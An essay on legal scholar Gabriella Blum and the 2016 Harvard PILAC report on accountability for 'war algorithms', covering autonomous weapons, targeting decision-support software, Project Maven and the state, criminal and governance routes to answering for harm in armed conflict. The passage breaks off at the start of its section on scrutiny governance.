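# Gabriella Blum on autonomous weapons and accountability for algorithms in war

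## Who Gabriella Blum is and what the accountability problem is

Gabriella Blum is an Israeli-born legal scholar who holds the Rita E. Hauser chair of human rights and humanitarian law at Harvard Law School. She works mostly on the law of war, counterterrorism and international negotiation. Her name comes up in debates about autonomous weapons because of *War-Algorithm Accountability*, a report she published in August 2016 with her colleagues Dustin Lewis and Naz Modirzadeh. Lewis, Blum and Modirzadeh (2016) asked who should answer for the algorithms that armed forces use in war, including algorithms that are not part of any weapon. They wrote the report for the Program on International Law and Armed Conflict (PILAC), a research programme at Harvard Law School. Blum was its faculty director and still is, according to the school's *Gabriella Blum* profile.

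The law in question is international humanitarian law (IHL), also known as the law of armed conflict. It governs how the parties to a war may fight, whatever their reasons for going to war. Soldiers may kill enemy soldiers, and they may launch an attack that they expect to kill civilians if the expected harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate. They may not aim at civilians, and they must presume that a person is a civilian when in doubt. In HLS PILAC's *Executive Summary* of the report, Blum and her co-authors note that international law accepts far more death and destruction in war than in peace, so a malfunction or a hacked system can have much graver consequences in war.

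An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. States still dispute the exact definition. Some people use the term for an automated part of an existing weapon, while others reserve it for a platform that can sense, learn and launch attacks. Armed forces have relied on algorithms to identify and intercept incoming missiles for decades, first at sea and later on land.

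### The accountability gap

Suppose an army sends an armed drone to patrol a road for six hours and destroy any enemy rocket launcher it finds. The drone's software learned to recognise launchers from thousands of images. In the fourth hour a farmer drives by with irrigation pipes stacked on a flatbed truck. The software classifies the truck as a launcher, and the drone kills the farmer and two passengers.

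No one intended to kill the passengers. The officer who ordered the patrol had read test results showing a low error rate, the engineers who trained the software had never heard of the road, and the manufacturer delivered what the contract described. War crimes generally require that the accused intended the wrong or knew it would happen, so a prosecutor would have little basis for a case. The passengers' families might seek reparation from the state, but they would first have to show that the strike broke a rule of international humanitarian law, and an honest, reasonable mistake about a target does not always do so.

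The accountability gap is the claim that when an autonomous weapon causes unlawful harm, no person or body will be answerable for it. Blum and her co-authors name four concepts that the law of war depends on and that some algorithms seem to challenge: attribution, control, foreseeability and reconstructability. In the case of the farmer's truck, the questions are whose act the strike was, whether anyone could have stopped it, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and whether investigators can work out afterwards why the software classified pipes as rockets. Foreseeability and reconstructability are especially hard to establish when software learns from data, since people may be unable to anticipate its output or explain it later.

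Human soldiers make terrible mistakes too. Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum (2017), in *The Pentagon’s New Algorithmic-Warfare Team*, concede that human analysts also find it hard to judge who is a civilian. The difference they see is that armies train people beforehand and can investigate and punish them afterwards, though imperfectly, whereas it is unclear what "training" or "accountability" would mean for an algorithm.

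Another worry is that the wrong person will be held accountable. In the report's conclusion, Blum and her co-authors cite the researcher M. C. Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, and in a complex automated system the nearest human may similarly absorb the blame, even if that person had little real control. In the drone case, a junior operator who had four seconds to look at a blurred image and did not press "abort" might be held responsible for the deaths, arguably wrongly.

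In an essay for the *Harvard National Security Journal*, Bo (2025) disputes the idea that mistakes in war will always leave gaps in accountability, and traces part of the error to a flawed comparison between human and machine accuracy. Blum and her co-authors think existing law already deals with many of the concerns about autonomous weapons but may not be sufficient for all of them, which is not quite a claim that a gap exists.

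### From drones to robot spiders

Blum came to these questions as a government lawyer. According to The Intercept's *Israel’s Gabriella Blum Helped Write the Laws of Drone Warfare* (2018), she finished school too young for military service, and the Israel Defense Forces suggested that she travel and call back in two years, but she joined a programme for future army lawyers instead. She then spent seven years as a senior legal adviser in the international law department of the military's legal corps and one as a strategy adviser to Israel's National Security Council, before joining the Harvard faculty in 2005. The Intercept's headline says that she helped write the law of drone warfare and later had regrets.

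The targeted killings by drone of the early 2000s drew Blum's attention to the spread of weapons technology, and especially to who could get hold of it. Military aircraft belong to states, whereas drones are available to everyone, and she told Harvard Law School that "there is just no way to contain the technology". She was talking about the availability of drones, which is a separate problem from whether to ban autonomous weapons.

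Blum (2012) wrote about this worry in *Invisible Threats*, an essay for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. It opens with a spider in the shower. The spider may be real, and either harmless or venomous, or it may be a cheap surveillance robot that a neighbour is watching through from a sports bar. It may also be a robot that a business competitor has sent to kill. In that case, the robot draws a drop of blood, the competitor's phone matches the DNA against a commercial database, and the robot injects an undetectable poison. The competitor, who is on holiday in Provence, then presses a self-destruct button.

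Blum argues that three features of such weapons make violence easier and more tempting: proliferation, remoteness and concealment. The shorter version of the essay, which the Hoover Institution published, explains why. Governments can generally monitor, deter and bargain with one another, but policing millions of individuals, some of whom may build their weapons at home, is much harder. Distance makes killing feel like a game on a screen. Concealment does the most damage to the law, because courts and retaliatory strikes both depend on someone being able to trace an attack to its source, and a killer who expects never to be found has little reason to hold back. Wittes (2012), in *Gabriella Blum on Spiders and "Invisible Threats"*, quotes Blum as calling weapons that are distant, invisible and untraceable all at once "perfect weapons".

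Such weapons are also hard to fit into the categories lawyers use to classify violence. If the competitor with the spider lives abroad, it is unclear whether the killing is a murder for the police or an attack for the army, and very different rules apply to each. Blum argued that the lines between war and crime, citizen and alien, and private and public were becoming too vague to support regulation. She expected defence to move towards both global policing and private protection between individuals, and governments to gain more power as well.

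Blum described the estimate that insect-sized drones would be operational by 2030 as uncertain. She also gave some of the evidence against her own argument. New weapons have often prompted fears of Armageddon, and sometimes bans in advance, such as the 1899 treaty against warfare from balloons, "and yet the world still stands". In Rwanda, killers murdered 800,000 people in a hundred days with little more than machetes, so mass killing does not require advanced technology. She answered that simpler means of killing might still make violence more likely, and that lethal miniature robots would probably spread faster than any social force that makes people less violent.

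The essay grew out of a joint project with Benjamin Wittes, the editor in chief of *Lawfare*, a website on national security law. In *The Future of Violence*, Wittes and Blum (2015) widened the argument from robots to biotechnology and networked computers. On the day the book was published, they asked how to govern a world in which "anyone can attack anyone from anywhere". They framed the question through the social contract of Enlightenment political theory, in which people give up some liberty in exchange for the state's protection. That exchange starts to look like a bad deal if the state can no longer protect them.

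Much of the book is about what governments should do to meet their obligations. American University's *Book Review*, by Kathryn Urban, summarizes the proposals. Wittes and Blum want wider surveillance powers, which they compare to the patrols Rome put on its roads after bandits began using them. They want manufacturers of robotic, biological and computer components to build in safety features, much as carmakers must fit airbags, and they want liability standards for software. Urban admired the political theory but found the remedies too dependent on legislation and regulation, with little on what armed forces or executive agencies could do. She also thought the book failed to explain how international policing could grow beyond liaison bodies such as Interpol.

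The essay and the book are mainly about dangerous technology in many private hands, so they are poor guides to Blum's position on autonomous weapons, though they are sometimes treated as early statements of it. The Brookings Institution's *Confronting national security threats in the technology age* (2015), an announcement of the book's launch, describes the subject as technology "when acquired by hostile groups or individuals". A reviewer in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* read *The Future of Violence* as being about how technology has changed the nature of peace. The 2016 report, by contrast, is about accountability in armed conflict.

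Accountability fails for different reasons in the two settings. The murderer who sent the spider into the shower has a motive but is hard to find. After the drone strike on the farmer's truck, investigators could probably name everyone involved within a day, but perhaps none of them did anything a court would punish. The state's role also differs. The 2015 book presents the state as a protector that needs more power, while the 2016 report presents states and their armed forces as the most obvious of those who should account for the power they hold.

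Some of the book's ideas carry over to the 2016 report. Blum and her co-authors observe that much of the relevant technology has both civilian and military uses, that its cost is falling, often steeply, and that many kinds of actor will probably be able to use it. The book also discusses safety features at the design stage, and the report includes technical design among the less formal means of holding people to account.

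### What Blum has signed, and what she has not

Blum's recorded views on algorithms in war are in three texts, all written with Lewis and Modirzadeh. The 2016 report is by far the longest. Anderson (2016), in *War-Algorithm Accountability*, a review in *Lawfare*, counted 244 pages, of which the report proper takes up about 100. Most of the rest is two appendices that catalogue what states said about autonomous weapons at meetings in Geneva in 2015 and 2016. In September 2016, Blum, Lewis and Modirzadeh (2016) summarised the report in a short *Lawfare* article, *Accountability for Algorithmic Autonomy in War*, and urged readers to consider both formal and informal kinds of accountability.

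The third text, the *Lawfare* article of June 2017, has the most concrete example. The Pentagon had just created a team for "algorithmic warfare", and its first assignment was to field software that would help analysts get through drone video from Iraq and Syria. Lewis and colleagues point out that labelling a figure in a video may involve deciding whether that person is a combatant, a civilian or a medic, which under IHL is a key factor in whether soldiers may attack. The software can therefore contribute to an unlawful killing even though it doesn't fire a weapon.

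Blum's contribution to these texts cannot be separated from that of her co-authors. The order of names does not help, because PILAC lists Lewis first, while the law school cites the report as Blum, Lewis and Modirzadeh (2016), *War-Algorithm Accountability*. No statement by Blum alone on autonomous weapons or military AI has been found from 2023 to 2026 or from the years just before. Her recent articles on the law school's list deal with international apologies, the influence of international criminal law on the battlefield, and the "unable or unwilling" doctrine on the use of force in another state's territory.

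PILAC kept working on war algorithms, but under other researchers' names. In *AI Initiative Supporting Independent Analysis on the Algorithms of War*, Hwang announced a two-year, $280,000 grant to Modirzadeh and Lewis for work on the subject and did not mention Blum. It would be a mistake to attribute the programme's later papers to her.

PILAC is also easy to confuse with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, as Anderson warned his readers. The clinic writes with Human Rights Watch, the advocacy organisation. Their joint 2012 report preceded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which began in April 2013 and seeks a preemptive ban, meaning a treaty that prohibits these weapons before they come into general use. Human Rights Watch (2016) renewed the case for a ban in December 2016, a few months after Blum and her co-authors published their report.

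PILAC dates from 2014 and has a different purpose. The programme states on its *About PILAC* page that it does not engage in advocacy and takes no institutional positions on contested questions, though its contributors may. The 2016 report therefore presents the views of Blum, Lewis and Modirzadeh, who wrote it. Harvard has no single view on a ban. Lawyers at the clinic have campaigned for one, while these three, in the same law school, think the choice between banning and regulating is badly framed. The Swiss foreign ministry funded PILAC's creation, and Switzerland is one of the five states whose approaches to military autonomy the report examines.

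## What the 2016 report means by a war algorithm

An algorithm is a procedure that a person or a machine can follow step by step. Armies use many written ones, such as the checklist an artillery officer works through before firing. Blum and her co-authors count an algorithm as a war algorithm if it is expressed in computer code, takes effect through a constructed system, and can operate in relation to armed conflict.

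The officer's checklist does not meet the definition because it is not code. The constructed system can be almost anything people build, such as a gun turret, a missile battery or a vehicle. In Inverse's *War Algorithms Will Save Lives Unless They Kill Us All*, Lewis describes it as a manufactured platform that can gather information and help make a choice that is at least partly algorithmic. In *War algorithms and international law*, an interview for PHAP, an association of humanitarian professionals, Lewis explains that by using the phrase "constructed system", the authors also avoid having to define a robot.

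The algorithm only has to be capable of operating in a war, so the developer's intentions do not matter. Route-planning software for delivery vans counts as a war algorithm if an army could use it to move ammunition.

Harvard Law School PILAC's executive summary of the report reduces the definition to two core ingredients, the code and a "suitably capable" constructed system. Such a system can help make and carry out a "decision" or "choice" without further human intervention. The authors usually put those words in quotation marks because what it means to decide is one of the questions they raise.

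This stated concern is narrower than the definition. It does not extend to a payroll program on an army laptop, which the definition covers if read literally. It is less clear whether the concern extends to software that only gives advice, since a person must act before the advice has any effect. The words "help make" suggest that it does, and the authors' 2017 article on the Pentagon treats such software as included.

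### Why algorithms rather than weapons

The focus changed partly because states could not agree on what an autonomous weapon is. By 2016 they and their advisers had discussed "lethal autonomous robots", "lethal autonomous weapons systems" and "intelligent partnerships", and had proposed standards from "meaningful human control" to "appropriate levels of human judgment". The report profiles more than three dozen weapons and platforms that at least one commentator had called autonomous. Sowemimo (2026) was still comparing rival definitions, some based on how the machine works and others on the task it performs.

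Lawyers can usually work without much technical detail. They can apply the rule on attacks to what a tank crew did without knowing how the tank's engine works. Blum and her co-authors argue that autonomous weapons are different, because a general legal analysis cannot begin until people agree on what kind of thing they are analysing. Focusing on algorithms offered a way around this problem because, as Lewis told Inverse, all of these systems use them, whether or not anyone calls the systems autonomous.

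The technology is also modular, so developers can move a component from one system to another. Code that recognises vehicles in a camera image can steer an ambulance around a parked truck or aim a gun at it. Much of this code has civilian origins. One of the report's examples is AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Technology companies used the same or a similar technique for facial recognition and advertising. The report warns that focusing only on weapons might thwart regulation, presumably because a rule about weapons would apply to the code only once somebody had connected it to a weapon.

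War algorithms can also serve purposes other than attack. Lewis told PHAP that algorithms might soon help to guard and transport detainees or control crowds in occupied territory. Aid workers might use them for remote surgery or to allocate food, water and shelter. A war algorithm can therefore be benign, and a humanitarian agency may be held accountable for one.

The report's focus on code brings engineers as well as commanders within the scope of accountability, which it defines as a duty to account for the exercise of power over an algorithm's design, development or use. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, gives a practical reason for considering accountability from the design stage. It argues that brittleness and opacity are design problems, and that the conditions for overseeing a system are largely fixed once it is in service.

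### The four legal concepts under strain

Many war algorithms pose no special difficulty because they follow rules that a programmer wrote and can reread. The authors worry most about software that learns from data, which can complicate attribution, control, foreseeability and reconstructability in different ways.

Attribution means tying an act to whoever is answerable for it. Suppose a company trains a model to recognise military buildings, a contractor's staff label the images, an ally supplies phone records, and a headquarters sets the score above which the software flags a building. The software flags a school, and an aircraft bombs it. Everyone in the chain contributed, and it may be very hard to say whose mistake it was. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report for the Stockholm International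 Peace Research Institute, call this the "many hands problem". The problem is not wholly new. In the conclusion of the 2016 report, on the HLS PILAC website, Blum and her co-authors acknowledge that armed forces have long used distributed systems.

Control is the ability to direct a system or stop it. Christopher Ford of the US Naval War College told Inverse that Phalanx, a gun that defends American warships against missiles, could engage four or five of them in half a second. No sailor can veto individual shots at that speed, so people have to exercise control beforehand by limiting what kinds of target the gun may fire at, where and for how long. This is fairly easy for Phalanx because its task is so narrow, but people setting limits on software that learns may not know which behaviour they need to rule out.

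Software's behaviour is harder to foresee when it keeps learning after its designers have finished with it. Imagine a base whose sentry software retrains itself every week on footage from the gate. After a month of attacks by men on motorcycles, it has learned to classify motorcycles as a threat, and it identifies forty wedding guests as attackers. The designers tested the software before the attacks began. The Future of Life Institute's *Who's to Blame (Part 5)*, discussing American liability law, makes the general point that knowing how a type of system works may not be enough to foresee its behaviour, because one must also know what it has learned.

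As for reconstructability, suppose investigators looking into a strike from last year find that the software gave the dead man a score of 0.91, but engineers have since retrained the model four times and kept no copy of the version used that day. Better record-keeping would solve that problem, but rerunning the old version might only produce 0.91 again, without showing what in the man's movements or phone calls accounted for it. IHL requires states to investigate and repress violations, and Blanchard and Bruun report long-standing concerns that opaque systems may undermine states' ability to do so.

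### Three systems, two framings

Three systems that a military might use illustrate the practical difference between the two framings. The first is a missile interceptor on a ship. The second is software that ranks buildings for attack and sends the list to an officer, who approves or rejects each strike. The third assigns detainees to trucks, routes and departure times.

| System | What it does without further human action | Covered by a rule on autonomous weapons? | A war algorithm? |
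|---|---|---|---|
| Missile interceptor | Detects an incoming missile and fires at it | Yes | Yes |
| Target recommender | Ranks buildings for an officer to consider | No | Yes |
| Detainee transport planner | Assigns people to trucks, routes and times | No | Yes |

A weapons-only rule would cover only the interceptor, the oldest kind of technology in the table and arguably the least troubling, since it fires at missiles. The rule would not cover the recommender, because an officer has to approve each strike. Yet if the software misidentifies a clinic as a command post and the officer accepts the recommendation, the strike will still kill the people in the clinic.

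Whether a system intercepts targets or only recommends them can also depend on a setting. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage the target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages it independently. Blanchard and Bruun point out that this makes it doubtful that autonomous weapons and decision aids are separate categories. A rule that covers only autonomous weapons might apply to a Patriot battery in auto-fire mode but not in manual mode, even though its code is the same.

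The transport planner can get people killed even though it has nothing to do with weapons. Suppose its developers set it to minimise journey times, and it sends a truck full of prisoners down a road under shellfire. IHL obliges captors to move prisoners humanely and with precautions for their safety. A lawyer would want to know who chose journey time as the objective, whether anyone could have foreseen the route, and whether someone could have stopped the truck.

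### The Pentagon's algorithmic-warfare team

The authors applied the idea in a June 2017 *Lawfare* article on the Pentagon's Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, better known as Project Maven, which was to help analysts with drone video. The team was awaiting $70 million from Congress and planned to work in three 90-day phases. It would first label data and develop or acquire algorithms, then find the computing resources, and finally integrate the software into existing intelligence projects.

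Lewis and colleagues call this first assignment relatively modest, and they focus on the labelling. The labels bear on a person's legal status. They may also matter under the rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may open fire, because the American rules refer to "hostile intent". Lewis and colleagues ask whether the labelling would include hostile intent. For example, a drone might film a man digging beside a road at night, who could be burying a bomb or clearing a drain. If labellers mark enough such scenes as hostile, the software will learn to flag men who dig at night.

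The authors were also unsure whether algorithms could make some of the value judgments in IHL, which are quite unlike identifying a truck in an image. The law prohibits perfidy, which includes killing an enemy after pretending to surrender, and an algorithm would have to recognise the betrayal of confidence involved. An army may destroy civilian property only where the necessities of war "imperatively" demand it.

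In the longer term, the team was meant to work on much more than drone video. Its director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, mentioned logistics, communications, and command and control as possible uses. In December 2016, states had set up a group of experts in Geneva to consider lethal autonomous weapons, but Lewis and colleagues thought that a focus on weapons was "too constrictive" however well the group did. In their article, they discuss legal questions the software raises but give no evidence of harm, as they cite no strike that went wrong because of a label. They also concede that existing legal doctrines are not easy to translate into rules of engagement for war algorithms.

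### Is the concept too broad?

The term "war algorithm" covers both missile interceptors and software for distributing tents, so it is not much help to someone drafting a treaty. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection to the phrase "military AI" in *Stop Saying "AI"*. They go through systems for intelligence, targeting, swarms, logistics and office work, and argue that criticisms of one type often do not apply to another. In their view, nobody should try to regulate AI as such, in the military or anywhere else. The objection applies more strongly to "war algorithm", because the 2016 definition does not require that the software learn.

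Ford told Inverse more bluntly that armed forces have used algorithms for decades, that algorithms are not themselves a problem, and that things get interesting only with machine learning. Blum and her co-authors nearly agree, since they describe self-learning technology as central to their concern. Still, their definition does not require learning, and adding that requirement would have excluded some dangerous software. A hand-written rule that flags every adult man who visits a certain house twice in a week involves no learning, but using it to select targets could kill many civilians, such as postmen.

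Lewis answers the complaint about breadth by saying that "war algorithm" is not a legal or technical term of art. The 2016 report proposed the term to pick out technologies that deserve scrutiny and might need regulation. This defence is reasonable, but if the concept only identifies technologies to examine, states would still have to agree on which war algorithms a given rule covers, and that negotiation could easily stall in the same way as the one over autonomous weapons.

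Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar then at Yale, suggested a different remedy in the same article. The law regulates the design of weapons and the behaviour of combatants. Autonomous weapons fall somewhere between weapons and combatants, because they act independently but nobody can threaten them with punishment. Crootof thought they might need their own legal category. This category would cover the interceptor's more capable successors but not the transport planner.

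Anderson, the law professor who reviewed the report for *Lawfare*, called it "an important, original intervention" and broadly sympathized with its approach to accountability for machine code. He expected that his views on the law of war might lead him to different legal conclusions, but did not find that very interesting. He thought he probably also disagreed about the concepts of accountability and how the authors used them to bridge the gap between humans and machines, but he held off on a detailed critique.

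### Software that recommends targets

Software that recommends targets to people is the best case for the broad framing. Militaries have used computerised decision-support systems since the 1970s, when developers built them from elaborate decision trees. Wood and colleagues describe how machine learning has changed these systems. MetaConstellation, made by the American company Palantir, combines data from satellites, radar and social media posts, and the company says it can alert users when conditions they set are met.

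Blanchard and Bruun divide targeting into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets, carrying out the attack and assessing the results. Autonomous weapons operate only during the attack, whereas decision-support systems can be useful in every phase, although using them to set goals is still mostly an aspiration. Israel's Gospel system reportedly recommends targets in Gaza based on aggregated intelligence. Another Israeli system, "Where's Daddy?", reportedly uses phone locations to alert operators when a chosen target reaches a particular place.

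People tend to trust automated outputs over their own judgment, and software that speeds up targeting leaves them less time to exercise that judgment. Both can weaken the safeguard that human approval of a strike is meant to provide. An officer who has to clear 200 recommendations in a ten-hour shift has three minutes for each. Blanchard and Bruun warn that a system used like this can in effect become an autonomous weapon, with the operator passively approving whatever it recommends.

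Blanchard and Bruun think states could reasonably add decision support to the existing talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process, or take no specific approach to it. The main legal worry with autonomous weapons is whether users can foresee and control the effects, while with decision support it is whether people rely too heavily on the output when they make legal assessments. Tracing a decision may be especially hard with decision support, because the software can influence it long before anyone plans an attack. The four concepts in the 2016 report are therefore more useful for some war algorithms than for others. Blanchard and Bruun thank Lewis for his advice, so their report is not wholly independent of the Harvard work.

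Other writers have also moved beyond weapons. Bode (2025) observes in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that people at first examined military AI mostly in relation to weapon systems. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that protection for civilians may erode if armies substitute probabilistic outputs for the judgments that the law requires. Both works address the kind of problem that the 2016 report was meant to draw attention to, though neither shows that the report caused the change.

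Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. It clearly covers autonomous weapons, but whether it covers decision-support software is less clear, which leaves another gap in existing law. The International Committee of the Red Cross argues that states should review such software if it is part of a weapon platform or influences how forces use their weapons. States have not yet addressed the question systematically, so a program that helps choose thousands of targets might enter service without legal review, although a new rifle would require one.

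## Three routes to accountability and where each one fails

In *Mind the Gap* (2015), published the year before Blum and her co-authors' report, Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic argued that autonomous weapons create an accountability gap. They conceded that lawyers could fairly easily assign responsibility to the state that used the weapon, but they were concerned with the personal liability of people and companies. They valued personal liability because punishment deters future crimes and shows victims that a court recognises the wrong they suffered.

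### The gap according to Human Rights Watch

A crime generally consists of a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind. A weapon could carry out a prohibited act, such as attacking civilians, but it could not have the guilty state of mind. International courts also generally try only human beings, and a machine would not experience a sentence as punishment.

The people who make and operate the weapon would often escape accountability too. An operator would be directly responsible only for deploying it intending to commit a crime. Programmers and manufacturers would rarely have intended the attack, or even foreseen it. If somebody did mean harm, the operator and the programmers could blame each other, and a prosecutor might be unable to prove whose instructions led to the deaths.

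Command responsibility makes a superior criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish a subordinate's crime, if the superior had effective control over the subordinate and knew or had reason to know of the crime. Human Rights Watch finds four obstacles to applying this doctrine when the subordinate is a machine. First, a machine without intent commits no crime for which the commander could answer. Second, the commander may have had no warning. Third, nobody can punish a machine, and the commander may be unable to stop one that acts in a fraction of a second or has lost its communications link. Fourth, the commander may lack effective control for the same reasons, since courts define it as the material ability to prevent or punish.

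Victims could sue for damages instead. The organisation concentrates on American law, reasoning that a claim that fails in such a plaintiff-friendly system would probably fail elsewhere. The US government is immune from suits over policy choices, wartime combat and harm in foreign countries, and a strike abroad could easily fall under all three. Manufacturers share the immunity for combat. They are also immune if they followed precise, government-approved specifications and did not hide a known danger.

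A family that got past these immunities would still have to show that the weapon was defective. A court can infer a defect when a car's brakes fail, but not when a weapon kills civilians, because IHL permits some incidental civilian deaths and the weapon may have worked as designed. A no-fault fund, like those for people injured by vaccines, would avoid this problem. Human Rights Watch doubts that many governments would set one up, argues that compensation without blame is not accountability, and calls for a ban on the weapons instead.

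The immunities are a weak argument for an accountability gap specific to autonomous weapons, because they protect armed forces whatever weapon they use. One of the organisation's own examples is the airliner Iran Air Flight 655, which the American warship *Vincennes* shot down in 1988. The passengers' heirs could not sue the US government, even though the ship's crew had authorised the launch.

### One convoy, three routes

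Blum and her co-authors define accountability more widely. In their report's executive summary on the Harvard Law School PILAC website, they adapt a three-part scheme that a committee of the International Law Association devised for international organisations. The three parts are state responsibility, individual criminal responsibility and scrutiny governance. Blum and her co-authors use the last term for oversight that does not depend on proving liability.

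The following invented case illustrates how the three routes would work. An air force flies armed drones with targeting software that retrains itself on the results of earlier strikes. Over two months, the software learns that evenly spaced vehicles driving at night without headlights are usually carrying ammunition. Then the residents of a town, fearing an air attack, flee at night in eleven buses with the headlights off. The drones strike the convoy and kill forty people. The officer on duty had authorised attacks on supply columns in the area, and no one meant to attack civilians.

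### State responsibility

To succeed in a claim against the state, the families' lawyers must identify the rule, show a breach, attribute the breach to the state, deal with any excuse and establish what remedy the state owes.

Blum and her co-authors looked for a norm of customary international law specific to autonomous weapons, meaning one that states follow because they believe the law requires it. They found none in 2016, "at least not yet". Lawyers would therefore have to rely on the general rules that apply to a human pilot, including the duty to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military.

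Breach is probably the hardest step to argue. The air force would say that it reasonably mistook the buses for a supply column. The lawyers could reply that an air force has not taken feasible precautions if it lets its software retrain for two months without new tests. To prove this, they would need the training records, which the air force holds.

Attribution to the state is much easier. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) cites Article 4 of the United Nations' articles on state responsibility, which treats a state organ's conduct as the state's own. An air force is a state organ, so it does not matter whether a pilot or a program selected the buses. The paper adds that a state could keep all the records needed for attribution and never disclose them to its legislature or the public. In *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2022), Pacholska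 also examines mistaken targeting through state responsibility, and accepts that some military AI raises conceptual hurdles for individual responsibility.

The state might plead force majeure, an unforeseen event beyond its control. But a state cannot use that excuse if it assumed the risk of the event, as this one arguably did by letting the software retrain itself. If the claim against the state succeeded, the state would owe compensation, and perhaps an apology and a guarantee against repetition.

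Winning the legal argument would not necessarily get the families paid. They would usually need their own government to bring the claim, and it might have political reasons not to. The International Court of Justice can hear the case only if both states consent. Crootof reported in *War Torts* (2016) that only 72 of the UN's 193 members had accepted the court's compulsory jurisdiction, and that China, France, Russia and the United States had not.

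Crootof also discusses what happened after the *Vincennes* shot down Flight 655. The ship's Aegis combat system, running in a semi-autonomous mode, had labelled the airliner an F-14 fighter, and the crew authorised the launch despite data suggesting the plane was no threat. All 290 people on board died. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice, and the United States contested the court's jurisdiction. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million, but it never admitted fault, and the Navy never publicly punished anyone.

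A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured party can claim compensation. Crootof proposes the term "war torts" for serious violations of international humanitarian law that make a state liable whether or not anyone is guilty of a crime. For autonomous weapons, liability would be strict, so a state would have to pay even if it had taken reasonable care. Crootof suspects that states mind paying less than moral blame. Crootof also argues that carelessness would be nearly impossible to prove, and that strict liability would encourage states to use the weapons less often and more carefully. In Crootof's ideal version, a treaty would set up a special tribunal, and independent "International Representative Plaintiffs" would sue on victims' behalf.

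Under strict liability, the convoy's families would not have to argue over whether the retraining was careless. They might still have to argue over whether there was a breach, because a war tort is by definition a serious violation of IHL, and the air force's mistake may not have been one. If the regime dropped that requirement, states would have to pay for some lawful attacks and would probably resist the regime more strongly.

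The evidence on whether states would accept such a regime is mixed. They have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on civil liability for cross-border environmental damage, but few have entered into force. However, the United States paid about $32 million to injured civilians and bereaved families in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and the spring of 2007. Crootof takes voluntary payments like these as a sign that states might agree to a formal duty to pay.

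### Individual criminal responsibility

To convict, a court must find that the accused committed a crime within its jurisdiction without justification or excuse. A prosecution over the convoy would probably fail on the mental element, or guilty state of mind. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge. Customary law sometimes accepts recklessness, which means knowingly taking a risk. Carelessness is not enough, and the officer on duty sincerely believed that the drones were hunting supply columns.

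Heller, in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), thinks critics greatly exaggerate the difficulty of finding a culprit among the many people involved. More people may even help, since one of them may know what the others do not. Heller imagines a weapon that confuses police uniforms with military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it knew nothing of the flaw, but the programmer who tested it did, and Heller argues that a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. But aiding and abetting ordinarily requires someone else's crime, and the officer has not committed one, which weakens the example.

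If the air force kept using the software after the first strike on buses, its officers would find it harder to plead ignorance. Heller makes this point about any operator who knows that a weapon has acted unpredictably before. The scope of that warning is less clear. Human Rights Watch asks whether one robot's unlawful act would put commanders on notice about every robot with the same programming. If the software retrains itself, commanders might also argue that the version used in the first strike no longer existed.

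The general in charge of the drones would have less room to plead ignorance than the officer on duty, because the Rome Statute makes military commanders liable for crimes they "should have known" about. Prosecutors would also not have to identify the subordinate who committed the crime. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in Naser Orić's case that they need only show the culprits belonged to a unit or group under the commander's control. But someone in that group must have committed a crime, and in the convoy case it seems no one did.

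Heller accepts that this is an accountability gap but denies that it is unique to machines. A soldier who attacks an ambulance in the honest belief that it is a tank has not committed a war crime either, even if the mistake was grossly negligent. If a human pilot had mistaken the buses for a supply column, the families would still have had nobody to prosecute. Heller's concern is whether autonomous weapons will make such mistakes more often than soldiers do, and Heller expects the weapons eventually to comply with IHL better.

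Human Rights Watch and Heller disagree partly because they compare the machine with different soldiers. Human Rights Watch compares it with a soldier who commits a crime, whom a court can punish even if the commander knew nothing, while Heller compares it with one who makes an honest mistake. Heller's comparison seems to fit a strike on unlit buses at night better. It works less well for one of Crootof's examples, a ground robot that enters a remote village and kills everyone there. A soldier who did that could hardly claim it was a mistake, but a machine might do it because of an unforeseen fault.

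Bo's *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) replies to Heller and rejects the comparison between humans and machines altogether. If Bo is right that mistakes need not leave an accountability gap, one should not be accepted for the drones just because a careless pilot would also go free. The comparison also leaves out mistakes that people and software make together. In the convoy case, the software selected the buses within the area and kind of target the officer had chosen.

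Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, want judges to adapt criminal law to deal with the gap. They focus on AI decision-support systems and use Israel's use of Lavender and Gospel in Gaza as their case study. They propose that courts recognise "digital subordinates" and "digital co-perpetrators", so that command responsibility and accessory liability would cover crimes involving AI. They prefer this to strict liability. If a court treated the drones' software as a subordinate, it could ask whether the general should have known that unsupervised retraining was dangerous.

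Command responsibility requires that a subordinate has committed a crime. Heller reports that nearly all scholars, whether they support or oppose autonomous weapons, accept that it does not apply to machine subordinates. To apply it to machines, judges would have to drop the requirement of a guilty mind or attribute one to software, and defendants could fairly complain that the law was different when they acted. Crootof also treats criminal punishment without moral guilt as hard to justify, which counts against Scharf and Bazzy's proposal. The proposal would be easier to defend for a commander who had ignored clear warnings, because that commander would bear some guilt.

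### Scrutiny governance

Scrutiny governance covers how far people and organisations face, or should face, monitoring and regulation when they design, develop or use a war algorithm. It does not require a breach or a guilty mind, so it can start before anyone is killed. Blum and her co-authors include in it independent monitoring, new legal norms, non-binding resolutions, codes of conduct, technical design and self-regulation.

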